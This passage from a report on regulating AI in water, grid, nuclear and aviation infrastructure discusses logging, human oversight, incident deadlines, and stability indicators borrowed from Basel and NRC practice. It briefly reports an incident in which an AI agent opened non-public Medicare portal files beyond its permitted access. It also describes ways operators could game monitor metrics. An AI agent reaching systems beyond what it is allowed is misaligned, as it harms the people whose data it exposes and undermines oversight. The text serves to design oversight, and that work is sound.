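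Zheng and colleagues extend this to the assumptions that engineers write down for each component. They argue that the assumptions should have version numbers and change along with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation. An inspector could then see which assumptions applied on the day of an accident.

### The cyber agencies' guidance

The joint guidance that CISA and its eight partner agencies published in December 2025 is the most direct advice operators have on AI in operational technology. It covers four kinds of evidence that a safety case could use.

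The first kind of evidence is a log. CISA advises operators to list every AI component and whatever relies on it, and to record inputs, outputs and times. The log should also identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what changed a setting. This would be easy for the dosing model, because a year of its decisions fits in 105,120 spreadsheet rows. For the maintenance agent, the plant would also have to keep the documents and tool results that the agent read, or nobody could reconstruct why it chose a particular pump.

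CISA also advises operators to define a known good state that they can restore from a backup. At the waterworks, this might be the approved version of the model with its settings and alarm limits. Restoring it would undo a bad update, but it wouldn't help if the problem came from a change in the river.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance if the model's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements, and limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved. The dosing model makes 12 decisions an hour, so a person who had to approve each one would do little else. Where AI changes control logic directly, CISA suggests points at which a threshold or another sensor triggers human involvement. One such point is the 20 minutes the waterworks' supervisor has to cancel the valve closure, although this comes after an alarm, not before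 each dose.

The guidance sets some numerical targets in a fictional example about predicting generator failures. The project should warn of failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms need only be "rare", so an operator who copied the example would have a precise target for savings but not for the quality of the alarms.

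CISA states that the guidance imposes no requirements. It also acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. A regulator could still use the guidance as a checklist and ask why an operator hadn't followed it.

### NIST's two documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also issues voluntary guidance, and its work on infrastructure is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley announced a profile that would apply NIST's general framework for AI risk to critical infrastructure. The profile should help operators give developers and suppliers requirements they can act on. One example is a plant-monitoring system that detects when its surroundings have moved outside "verified regions of validity", a concept close to what this reference calls the operating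 envelope.

In the announcement, NIST invites operators to describe how they use AI, what confuses them and what gaps they see in existing guidance. As of June 2026, the web page for NIST's *Concept Note* had the announcement and a mailing list but no draft of the profile. Operators therefore know what kind of advice to expect, but not the specific advice on monitors.

NIST's other document, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), explains why detailed advice may take time. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and it sorts the subject into six categories. The examples in the table below come from the invented waterworks.

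| Category | NIST's question, shortened | A possible failure at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The model underdoses after the plant adds a second river |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | A server stops, and no new dose reaches the pump |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? | The supervisor can't tell why the dose doubled |
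| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | An intruder alters the turbidity readings |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Staff delete logs too early |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Twelve plants with the same model fail in the same flood |

The categories are useful because different people usually handle them. A security team might notice an altered reading and never ask what the model did with it. But a list of categories doesn't show operators how to monitor a system. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terms as nascent, and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. They leave open who should monitor, how often, and how much of the work software can do without a person checking it.

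The document focuses on generative AI, so its conclusion is too pessimistic for some industrial equipment. Engineers have used CUSUM and calibrated chlorine analysers for decades. The conclusion fits the maintenance agent much better than the dosing model, so a regulator could reasonably ask for firmer evidence about dosing than about maintenance plans.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is law, unlike the American documents. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool that only forecasts demand for a finance team would normally fall outside this definition.

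The dosing model is harder to classify. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that can underdose a town's water seems to meet that definition. But an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. By that description, a learned monitor at the waterworks would be high-risk, while the dosing model it monitors might not be. An operator who replaced a fixed alarm rule with a learned monitor to improve safety could therefore take on more legal duties.

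The Act places most duties on the supplier of a high-risk system, which it calls the provider. According to Nirujan and colleagues, providers must show evidence of risk management, continuous logging, robustness to unexpected conditions and meaningful human oversight. The Act also requires a plan for collecting data on the system's performance after launch. The operator must assign trained people to oversee the system, follow the instructions, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That is a short period for investigating slow drift, since if a model began to fail in spring and an investigator arrived in December, the operator may already have lawfully deleted the relevant entries.

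For infrastructure, providers generally assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the evidence before launch. An authority can ask for the documents later. The duty to report incidents is therefore more important, because a report may be the authority's first sign that something is wrong.

A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. If the waterworks' valve closed on a false alarm and cut off a town for six hours, the disruption would be serious, but staff could reverse it by opening the valve. The incident would still be reportable within 15 days if it seriously harmed someone's health.

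Both limits run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they control how quickly it tells the authority but not how quickly it finds out. If underdosing makes people seriously ill, a company that finds out within an hour normally has 15 days from then to report it, and a company that finds out after six months normally has 15 days from that point.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed infrastructure uses in August 2026, but the EU's Omnibus law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists by purpose, including infrastructure, and the August 2028 date covers AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

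As adopted, the Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This avoids sudden paperwork for old equipment, but it also gives a waterworks a reason to launch a model before the deadline and then put off improvements, even though the model needs updating as the river changes.

### Aviation, nuclear power and the grid

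Sectors with a long history of safety regulation are adding AI to their existing rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cover AI that assists people or works alongside them. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and certify aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The proposed rules and the standard mainly set objectives for applicants to meet, such as defining the operating envelope and showing that the system stays within it.

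Aviation has numerical targets, but they apply to failures of the aircraft's functions. A failure that would destroy a large aircraft must be extremely improbable, and engineers usually aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. If a monitor protects against such a failure, the team has to work out how reliable the monitor must be. A monitor for a less critical function has a less strict target.

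Nuclear regulators have taken a similar position. The Canadian, British and American regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. The non-binding paper advises developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much freedom the AI has to act, and to keep applying established nuclear safety principles. Those principles already lead to numerical limits for some equipment, such as one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary shutdown system at Sizewell B. The paper sets no comparable limit for an AI monitor.

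The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid. In 2024 it published a nonbinding white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper responds to rapid growth in research and products and to the grid's rising complexity. A 2025 ERCOT paper presents machine learning as a way to help operators decide faster at critical moments, but it is a grid operator's account of its own plans.

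An older NERC standard, TOP-010-1(i), comes closer to a rule about monitors. Before the blackout of August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed, and for over an hour its operators didn't realise that they were no longer receiving alarms. The standard now requires transmission operators to have a separate monitor that alerts them when their alarm processor has failed. The rule is binding and easy to check, but it addresses alarm systems that stop working, and a learned monitor is more likely to keep running and miss problems.

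### Flexible duties or fixed numbers

None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or a maximum detection delay for an AI monitor.

| Source | Binding? | What it asks for | Numbers it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | No | Logs, a known good state, thresholds for leaving AI control, people in the loop | Only in a fictional example, and none for alarm quality |
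| Sheh and Stanley | No | Comments on a planned profile | None |
| Rao and colleagues | No | Further research on monitoring | None for a monitor |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Logs, oversight, monitoring after launch, incident reports | Six months for logs; two or 15 days for most reports |
| EASA's proposal | Not yet | Evidence that the applicant has met a set of objectives | None for AI monitors in general |
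| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | No | Design that allows for AI failure | None for AI monitors |
| NERC's white paper | No | Consideration of AI's risks and benefits | None for AI monitors |

A monitor's detection rate means little without the model's failure rate. Suppose a regulator allows the waterworks at most one undetected bad dose a year. If the model sets one bad dose in 1,000, it makes about 105 a year, and the monitor has to catch about 99% of them. If the model sets one bad dose in 10,000, the monitor has to catch only about 90%. A fixed 95% requirement would approve a 95% monitor in the first case, though it would miss about five bad doses a year, and reject a 90% monitor in the second, though it would miss only about one.

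Operators could also meet a fixed detection rate in unhelpful ways. A monitor that raises an alarm on every dose catches 100% of the bad ones. One that engineers have tested only on sudden faults may reach 99% in those tests but miss most slow drift. SMIRK's monitor brought false detections within their limit, but it also rejected more than 2,500 correct detections of a construction worker. A regulator who set a required detection rate would also need to limit false alarms and specify which faults to test. The right choices differ between applications such as river and runway monitoring.

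Flexible duties also have a serious weakness, because nobody can fail them. An operator told to keep false alarms "rare" can call three a day rare, and an inspector has no basis for objecting. The operator can also decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results. Small companies may suffer most, because they can't afford to build a safety case with 34 items of evidence and would rather be told what to buy.

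Engineers have also set numerical failure limits for other safety equipment. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four levels for a safety function that acts only occasionally. At the lowest level, the function must fail on fewer than one in ten demands. Each higher level tightens the limit tenfold, to fewer than one in 10,000 at the highest. The operator chooses the level according to the hazard, and the function must then meet that level's limit.

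The figure covers the sensor, the logic and the valve together. If the waterworks' monitor caught exactly 90% of bad doses, the plant would fall short of even the lowest level, since any failure of the valve would push the total failure rate above one in ten. Applying the same levels to learned monitors would be difficult. As Nirujan and colleagues point out, traditional safety standards mostly assume that software behaves predictably, and a learned monitor can get worse when the data change, even if no component breaks.

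A regulator could set the limit on harm and let the operator decide how to divide the work between model and monitor. Before testing, the waterworks would have to state its monitor's detection rate, false-alarm rate and detection delay, and the kinds of fault the tests will include. It would then have to meet those numbers or openly ask to change them. Drinking-water rules already set a limit of this kind. Chlorine may not stay below 0.2 mg/l for more than 4 hours, but the rules don't specify how a plant must control its pump.

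This would work less well for the maintenance agent, because no instrument measures whether a plan was good. The regulator would have to rely more on hard rules, such as keeping two pumps available, and on a record of every time the agent tried to break those rules. Setting a detection rate for bad plans would be premature until the people who check the plans can agree on which ones are bad.

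## Stability signals that a regulator could use

A regulator that sets a limit on harm must also check, between inspections, whether each plant is likely to stay within it. One office may oversee hundreds of waterworks, and its staff cannot read 105,120 dosing decisions a year from each. The office needs a few stability signals, which are measurements from daily operation that show whether an AI system still behaves as it did at approval.

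Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, staff correct individual outputs; in systemic oversight, engineers look for trends; and in compliance oversight, officials enforce rules. Officials rely on data that staff and engineers collect, so a signal is practical only if the plant already has the data for it or can easily get it.

A useful signal would pass five tests:

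- It changes before people come to harm, with enough time left to act.
- It means the same thing at every site.
- An operator can't easily improve the number without improving the system.
- The operator can report it without handing over raw data or the supplier's model.
- Everyone knows in advance what the regulator will do at each value.

A regulator can compare sites only if they count events the same way. If one waterworks counts every switch to the fallback and another counts only those lasting more than an hour, their totals aren't comparable. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, points out that early cholesterol tests were likewise too inconsistent for valid comparisons between populations, until a US programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method.

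### Why incident reports arrive too late

Incident reports arrive too late to serve as stability signals. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. At least 44 of those days passed before the company knew. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened only the remaining days.

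In this case, OpenAI could log what its agent did, and the portal's operator could log who opened which files. The agent's log might not show that the files were non-public, and the portal's might not show that the visitor was an AI agent. A regulator would normally have neither log.

A routine count might have reached regulators sooner. Developers could report each month how often their agents reached systems outside an approved list, without describing what the agents found there. But a company that doesn't monitor its agents will report zero, so developers would also need to report the share of agent actions that their monitors checked.

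Tempest-Walters criticizes public incident databases more broadly for recording failures visible enough for somebody to report but almost nothing about routine use. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because ten incidents could come from a thousand uses or from a billion.

### Basel's traffic light for bank models

Bank supervisors have used a coloured signal for the quality of models since the 1990s. Each day, a bank's model forecasts its value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, set out the method in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Supervisors count the days in the last 250 on which the loss exceeded the forecast. Up to four such days is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red.

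The committee calculated how often luck alone would produce each count, assuming that the days are independent. An accurate model covers 99% of days.

| Days the forecast really covers | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

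No single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of those that cover only 98% of days. The yellow zone deals with this by requiring the bank to show that its model is sound, so the supervisor doesn't have to show that it is faulty.

The penalty is also proportionate. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital against losses equal to at least 3 times its forecast. Five exceptions added 0.40 to that multiplier, and ten added 1. Five exceptions in 250 days suggests 98% coverage. On a bell curve, the forecast would have to be about 14% larger to cover 99%, which is roughly the increase from adding 0.40 to a multiplier of 3.

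The current text, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. It also closes some loopholes. A day with missing data counts as an exception. The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if its positions hadn't changed that day, and the higher count applies. A trading desk whose model badly fails a related test must use a simpler standard formula. It can return to its own model only after passing that test and meeting the limit on exceptions over the previous 12 months.

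Adoption of the new text is slow. The EU has deferred its version of these market-risk rules to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). KPMG reports that the UK's rules on internal models will start on 1 January 2028, and that the British regulator opened a consultation in June 2026 on how to calibrate the main performance tests. Supervisors in both places still use the older traffic light test.

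Banks can stay in the traffic light's green zone by forecasting losses that are too large. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at large Canadian banks and found two on which losses exceeded the forecast. Accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. Ordinary caution may explain this, but regulators can't use the traffic light to distinguish caution from gaming. Inflating a forecast does cost the bank money, because it has to hold more capital. An AI signal would be easier to game if operators lost no money by distorting it.

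### Unplanned reactor shutdowns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used coloured indicators since 2000. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns over the past four quarters, adjusted for how long the reactor ran:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{unplanned shutdowns}}{\text{hours running}} \times 7{,}000$$

A reactor that runs 80% of the time operates for about 7,000 hours a year. Two shutdowns in 8,000 operating hours give a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours. A rate of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A white result brings extra inspection, and the response becomes stronger with each colour. The NRC based the limit for green on the industry's past performance and the higher limits on estimates of the risk to the reactor core.

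Operators report these figures themselves, and NRC inspectors check them. When the scheme was new, the industry worried that counting manual shutdowns could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor that needed it. Operators could likewise hesitate to switch an AI system to its fallback if a regulator penalised every switch.

Indicators can also stay green while a serious problem develops. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose indicators had been green, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. A count of shutdowns can't detect corrosion that hasn't yet caused one, so the NRC combines its indicators with inspections. The scheme may soon change, because the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its reactor oversight process and reduce unnecessary burdens.

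### Frequency scores on the grid

North American grid operators receive a score for how well they keep supply and demand in balance. If supply falls short anywhere on a connected grid, the frequency drops everywhere on it. NERC's Control Performance Standard 1 therefore measures whether each operator's errors make the shared frequency worse:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(2 - \frac{\text{average of } (e \times \Delta f)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

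Here *Δf* is how far the frequency is from its target, and *ε* is a target for how much the frequency typically varies. *e* is the operator's imbalance in megawatts divided by how strongly its area responds to frequency, which lets a regulator compare large and small areas.

Suppose an area responds by 1,000 MW per hertz, and *ε* is 0.018 Hz. If the area is 20 MW short while the frequency is 0.02 Hz low, *e* is −0.02 and the score for that minute is 77. If the area instead has a 20 MW surplus, it helps its neighbours and the score is 323. The operator's 12-month average must be at least 100.

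An average can hide short periods of poor performance. An older companion rule required each operator to stay within a fixed limit in 90% of the ten-minute periods in a month, which left about 72 hours a month with no limit. It also applied whether or not an imbalance was helping to stabilize the shared frequency. In 2016 NERC replaced it with a frequency-dependent limit that operators may not exceed for more than 30 consecutive minutes. Regulators of AI systems would probably also need both an average that reveals slow decline and a hard limit for short emergencies.

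### Candidates for AI systems

Operators could already produce most of the obvious signals from their logs, but each signal is easy to misread or distort if the operator reports it without the others.

| Signal | Changes before harm? | How an operator could distort it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time outside the operating envelope | Yes | Widen the envelope | Any change to the envelope |
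| Fallback activations | Usually | Loosen the alarm limits | Hours of model control and current limits |
| Operator overrides | Sometimes | Press staff to accept the model's outputs | Share of overrides that later tests supported |
| Error against delayed ground truth | If it grows slowly | Take samples on easy days | Random sampling times and missing samples |
| Miss rate on planted faults | Yes | Adjust the monitor to known faults | Results for each kind of fault |
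| Detection delay | Yes | Leave missed faults out of the average | Number missed and the longest delay |
| Unannounced model changes | Yes | Describe a change as maintenance | A fingerprint of each version |

Overrides are the hardest signal to interpret. Gaube and colleagues say that people should ideally override wrong outputs and trust good ones, but a simple count doesn't show whether they are doing so. If overrides at a plant fall from 20 a month to two, the model may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. Staff could find out by planting a bad output, such as a maintenance plan that would leave the town with one pump. If the supervisor approves that plan, the low count is a bad sign. The software would have to block the plan from taking effect.

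Calculating average detection delay requires a fixed rule for counting faults that the monitor never finds. Suppose a monitor finds nine planted faults in 20 minutes each and the tenth after 300, for an average of 48 minutes. If the operator instead stops the test after an hour and leaves out the tenth fault, the average falls to 20 minutes, so missing a fault improves the monitor's result.

Software can detect unannounced changes by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. The regulator can compare this code with the approved version's code without seeing the model. Morgan (2026) proposes recording the model version, data, settings and policies together, so that changes outside the model also show up. The proposal is conceptual, and Morgan didn't test it in an organisation. An operator can't fingerprint a model that runs on a supplier's servers, and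 would have to replay a fixed set of requests to check for changes.

The maintenance agent needs different records because its plans have no single right answer. Tempest-Walters proposes eight standard fields for every exchange between an expert and an AI system. For the agent, three would record the task, the recommended outage and the reasons given for it. One would grade how much harm a wrong answer could do, and two would score whether the plan follows policy and whether evidence supports the reasons. The last two would show whether the supervisor overrode the plan and what replaced it. A regulator could then compare override rates across companies without access to any model.

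A language model fills in most of those fields, including the scores, so it might make the same mistakes as the agent. In a small trial on published conversations, the scoring model gave reproducible scores in two runs, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Tempest-Walters leaves to future work whether the scores are reliable at scale and whether they are linked to actual harm. The override field is more useful for now because it records what a person did.

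Basel's count would transfer well to the dosing model. Engineers could make the model predict a range that should contain the chlorine reading at the tank outlet 99% of the time. Each day, software would pick one reading at random and check whether it fell inside the range. The regulator could then use Basel's zones unchanged. Checking one reading a day also makes the readings less dependent on each other, although a week-long problem could still cause several exceptions.

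Unlike a bank, the waterworks would face no penalty for making its range too wide. A range from 0 to 4 mg/l would almost never be wrong, but it would be useless. The waterworks therefore also has to report the average width of its ranges.

### A quarterly return for the waterworks

A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours and 25,920 dosing decisions. The invented waterworks could summarise them on one page:

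| Measurement | Expected from approval | This quarter | Amber from | Red from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of model control | 2,000 | 2,010 | Under 1,700 | Under 1,200 |
| Hours with water outside the envelope | 60 | 55 | 120 | 240 |
| Decisions the model made outside the envelope | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Fallback activations | 5 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Overrides that a water test did not support | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
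| Daily readings outside the predicted range, last 250 days | 2.5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Average width of the predicted range (mg/l) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average dose error against delayed ground truth (mg/l) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Planted faults missed, out of 90 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| Longest delay for a detected planted fault (minutes) | 45 | 45 | – | Over 45 |
| Unannounced changes to model or monitor | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

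Two measurements are amber. An accurate range would produce seven or more exceptions only 1.4% of the time, and the average dose error is 60% higher than at approval. The water has mostly stayed inside the envelope and the monitor still detects planted faults, so the regulator would suspect a change that the meters don't measure, such as ammonia in the river. Fallbacks haven't increased, which suggests that the error isn't yet large enough to trigger alarms.

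The limits for planted faults follow Basel's method. If the monitor misses 10% of faults, as it did at approval, the chance of 14 or more misses in 90 tests is 6%, and the chance of 21 or more is about 1 in 5,600. If its miss rate doubled to 20%, the monitor would still be rated green in about 12% of quarters. The limits for fallbacks use the same method, with an average of five a quarter. A regulator would also have reason to ask about a quarter with no fallbacks, because this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time and someone might have switched off the monitor. The other amber and red limits are invented judgements, which a real regulator would have to justify.

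The return also needs stated consequences. An amber result could require a written explanation within 30 days, with the burden of proof on the operator. A red result could restrict the model to giving advice until the plant finds the cause and completes a green quarter. A missing figure would count as red, so that an operator could not avoid a red result by losing data.

An amber result shouldn't carry a penalty, because healthy plants will often get one. If the results for fallbacks, readings outside the range and planted faults were independent, about 22 in 100 healthy plants would have at least one amber result among these three in a given quarter. Unlike a single operator, the regulator can compare plants. If 12 healthy plants used the same model, there would be about a 3% chance that four or more would have an amber count of readings outside the range in the same quarter. Four amber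 counts would therefore suggest a fault in the shared model, even if each operator had a plausible explanation.

A quarterly return is too slow for emergencies. A fault that began on the first day of the quarter wouldn't appear in a return for 90 days, longer than the delay in the Medicare case. Operators should therefore report red results by the next business day, and regulators should use the quarterly return to detect slow changes. When a fault needs a response within minutes, the plant's own monitor has to provide it.

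### Single scores for stability

A regulator with hundreds of these returns might prefer one number for each plant. But if the waterworks scored each measurement as 0 for green, 1 for amber and 2 for red, the average would be 2/11, or 0.18, which looks healthy but hides the pattern that points to the river. Three recent proposals are more sophisticated, but nobody has shown that any of them works in infrastructure.

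Reinertsen (2026), in *Inference Headroom Ratio*, proposes a measure of how close a system is to failing:

$$\text{IHR} = \frac{C}{U+K}$$

*C* is the system's capacity to make sound inferences, *U* is the uncertainty of its environment and *K* is the burden of constraints such as infrequent retraining. In 400 simulated trials, the risk of collapse rose sharply when the ratio fell below about 1.19. A feedback controller that raised *C* whenever the ratio fell cut the collapse rate from 79.4% to 58.7%. This is a reduction of 20.7 percentage points, or 26.1% of the original rate, although it is given in the paper's text as 26.1 percentage points.

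The threshold mostly reflects how Reinertsen built the simulation, which lowers accuracy according to a fixed equation in *U* and *K* and defines collapse as accuracy below 74%. With *U* equal to *K* and no random noise, that equation gives collapse at a ratio of 1.18. Reinertsen argues that the sharp transition doesn't just restate the equation, but the trials could hardly have shown that the ratio was useless.

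Applying the ratio to a real plant would be even harder, because Reinertsen says its three inputs are "not directly observable in general". An operator who estimated *C* at 1.2, *U* at 0.6 and *K* at 0.5 would get a ratio of 1.09, below the threshold. Lowering the estimate of *K* to 0.3 would raise the ratio to 1.33 without any change to the plant. In another simulation, the average ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.99 as noise increased, because occasional values of *U* or *K* near zero produced very large ratios. Reinertsen calls this a numerical artefact, but an index that can improve as conditions worsen isn't ready for regulatory use.

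*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) combines four measurements of a model's fairness and stability into a weighted score, where 1 is best. The measurements are how much different fairness measures disagree, how quickly that disagreement changes with the decision threshold, and the gaps between demographic groups in false positives and in false negatives. Alsayed applied the score to face-recognition results in offline tests.

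The published scores are 0.48 for the original model and 0.71 and 0.52 for two attempts to improve it. Equal weights would give 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50, and no single set of weights gives both 0.48 and 0.71. A gain of 0.23 would require at least 69% of the weight to be on the disagreement between fairness measures and the gap in false negatives, and the original model would then score at most 0.41. Alsayed says the weights came from judgement about the domain, but a regulator would need to know them exactly.

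The score can also rise while a model gets worse. The model that scored 0.52 was less accurate than the original (75.1% against 78.1%) and had a higher average false-negative rate (50.8% against 42.9%). The formula leaves out overall accuracy, so neither change lowered the score. A waterworks with a similar score could dose all kinds of water equally badly and still look stable.

CENTRY, a framework by Banerjee and Raju, would estimate separate risks from an AI system's data, hardware and model. It predicts how the system will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and infers which component is the likely cause. In their example, an assistant for clinicians gives an overconfident answer that CENTRY had rated 4% likely. The surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.2, which is above the alarm limit of 2.5. CENTRY estimates the risk from the data at 0.977.

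Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities for this example, and they say they haven't yet validated the framework experimentally. CENTRY therefore has less empirical support than the other two proposals, although it has more formal theory. Banerjee and Raju do describe a good test for such an index, which is to damage one component on purpose and check that its risk estimate rises while the others stay steady. A regulator could require this test of any composite index. At the waterworks, engineers could feed the model faulty turbidity readings and see whether the risk estimate rose for the data or for the model.

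Until a composite score passes such tests on real plants, regulators would do better with separate measurements. They might use the composite to help choose which plant to visit first, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether a model keeps its approval.

### Confidentiality, cost and teaching to the indicator

Most of the return consists of counts and times, and nobody can reconstruct a model from its fingerprint, so the objection suppliers may raise about trade secrets is weak. Security is a better reason for caution, because an attacker would like to know which planted faults a monitor misses. The regulator could publish the colours and keep the details private. The NRC similarly publishes its safety indicators but withholds some details about security.

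The burden falls mostly on small plants. If checking one dose a day by hand takes 15 minutes, that adds about 23 hours a quarter to the time spent preparing the return, which a plant with two staff would notice. Checking once a week would save most of that time, but the plant would then need almost five years to collect 250 readings. Small plants that use the same supplier's model could pool their readings instead, as long as the regulator could still see each plant's results. Once engineers have built the planted tests, software can run them with little extra work.

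The most serious objection is that operators will learn to satisfy the indicator. They could tune the monitor to the planted faults or find reasons not to count a fallback. The regulator can make this harder by having an independent laboratory choose new faults each quarter and by checking a random sample of the raw logs during inspections. It can also avoid penalising fallbacks that later tests show were justified, so that staff have no reason to delay them. These measures reduce gaming but don't remove it, since an operator can still concentrate on what it has to report and neglect the rest.

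In 1996 the Basel Committee faced a related objection, that its test couldn't reliably separate good models from bad ones. It replied that a clear but imperfect framework was better than relying purely on judgement. This argument is persuasive for the dosing model, because an outsider can check most of its figures against measurements of the water, but weaker for the maintenance agent, whose scores would depend on another language model. A regulator could start with the dosing return and collect the agent's figures for a year or two without attaching penalties to them, to learn which ones change before something goes wrong.
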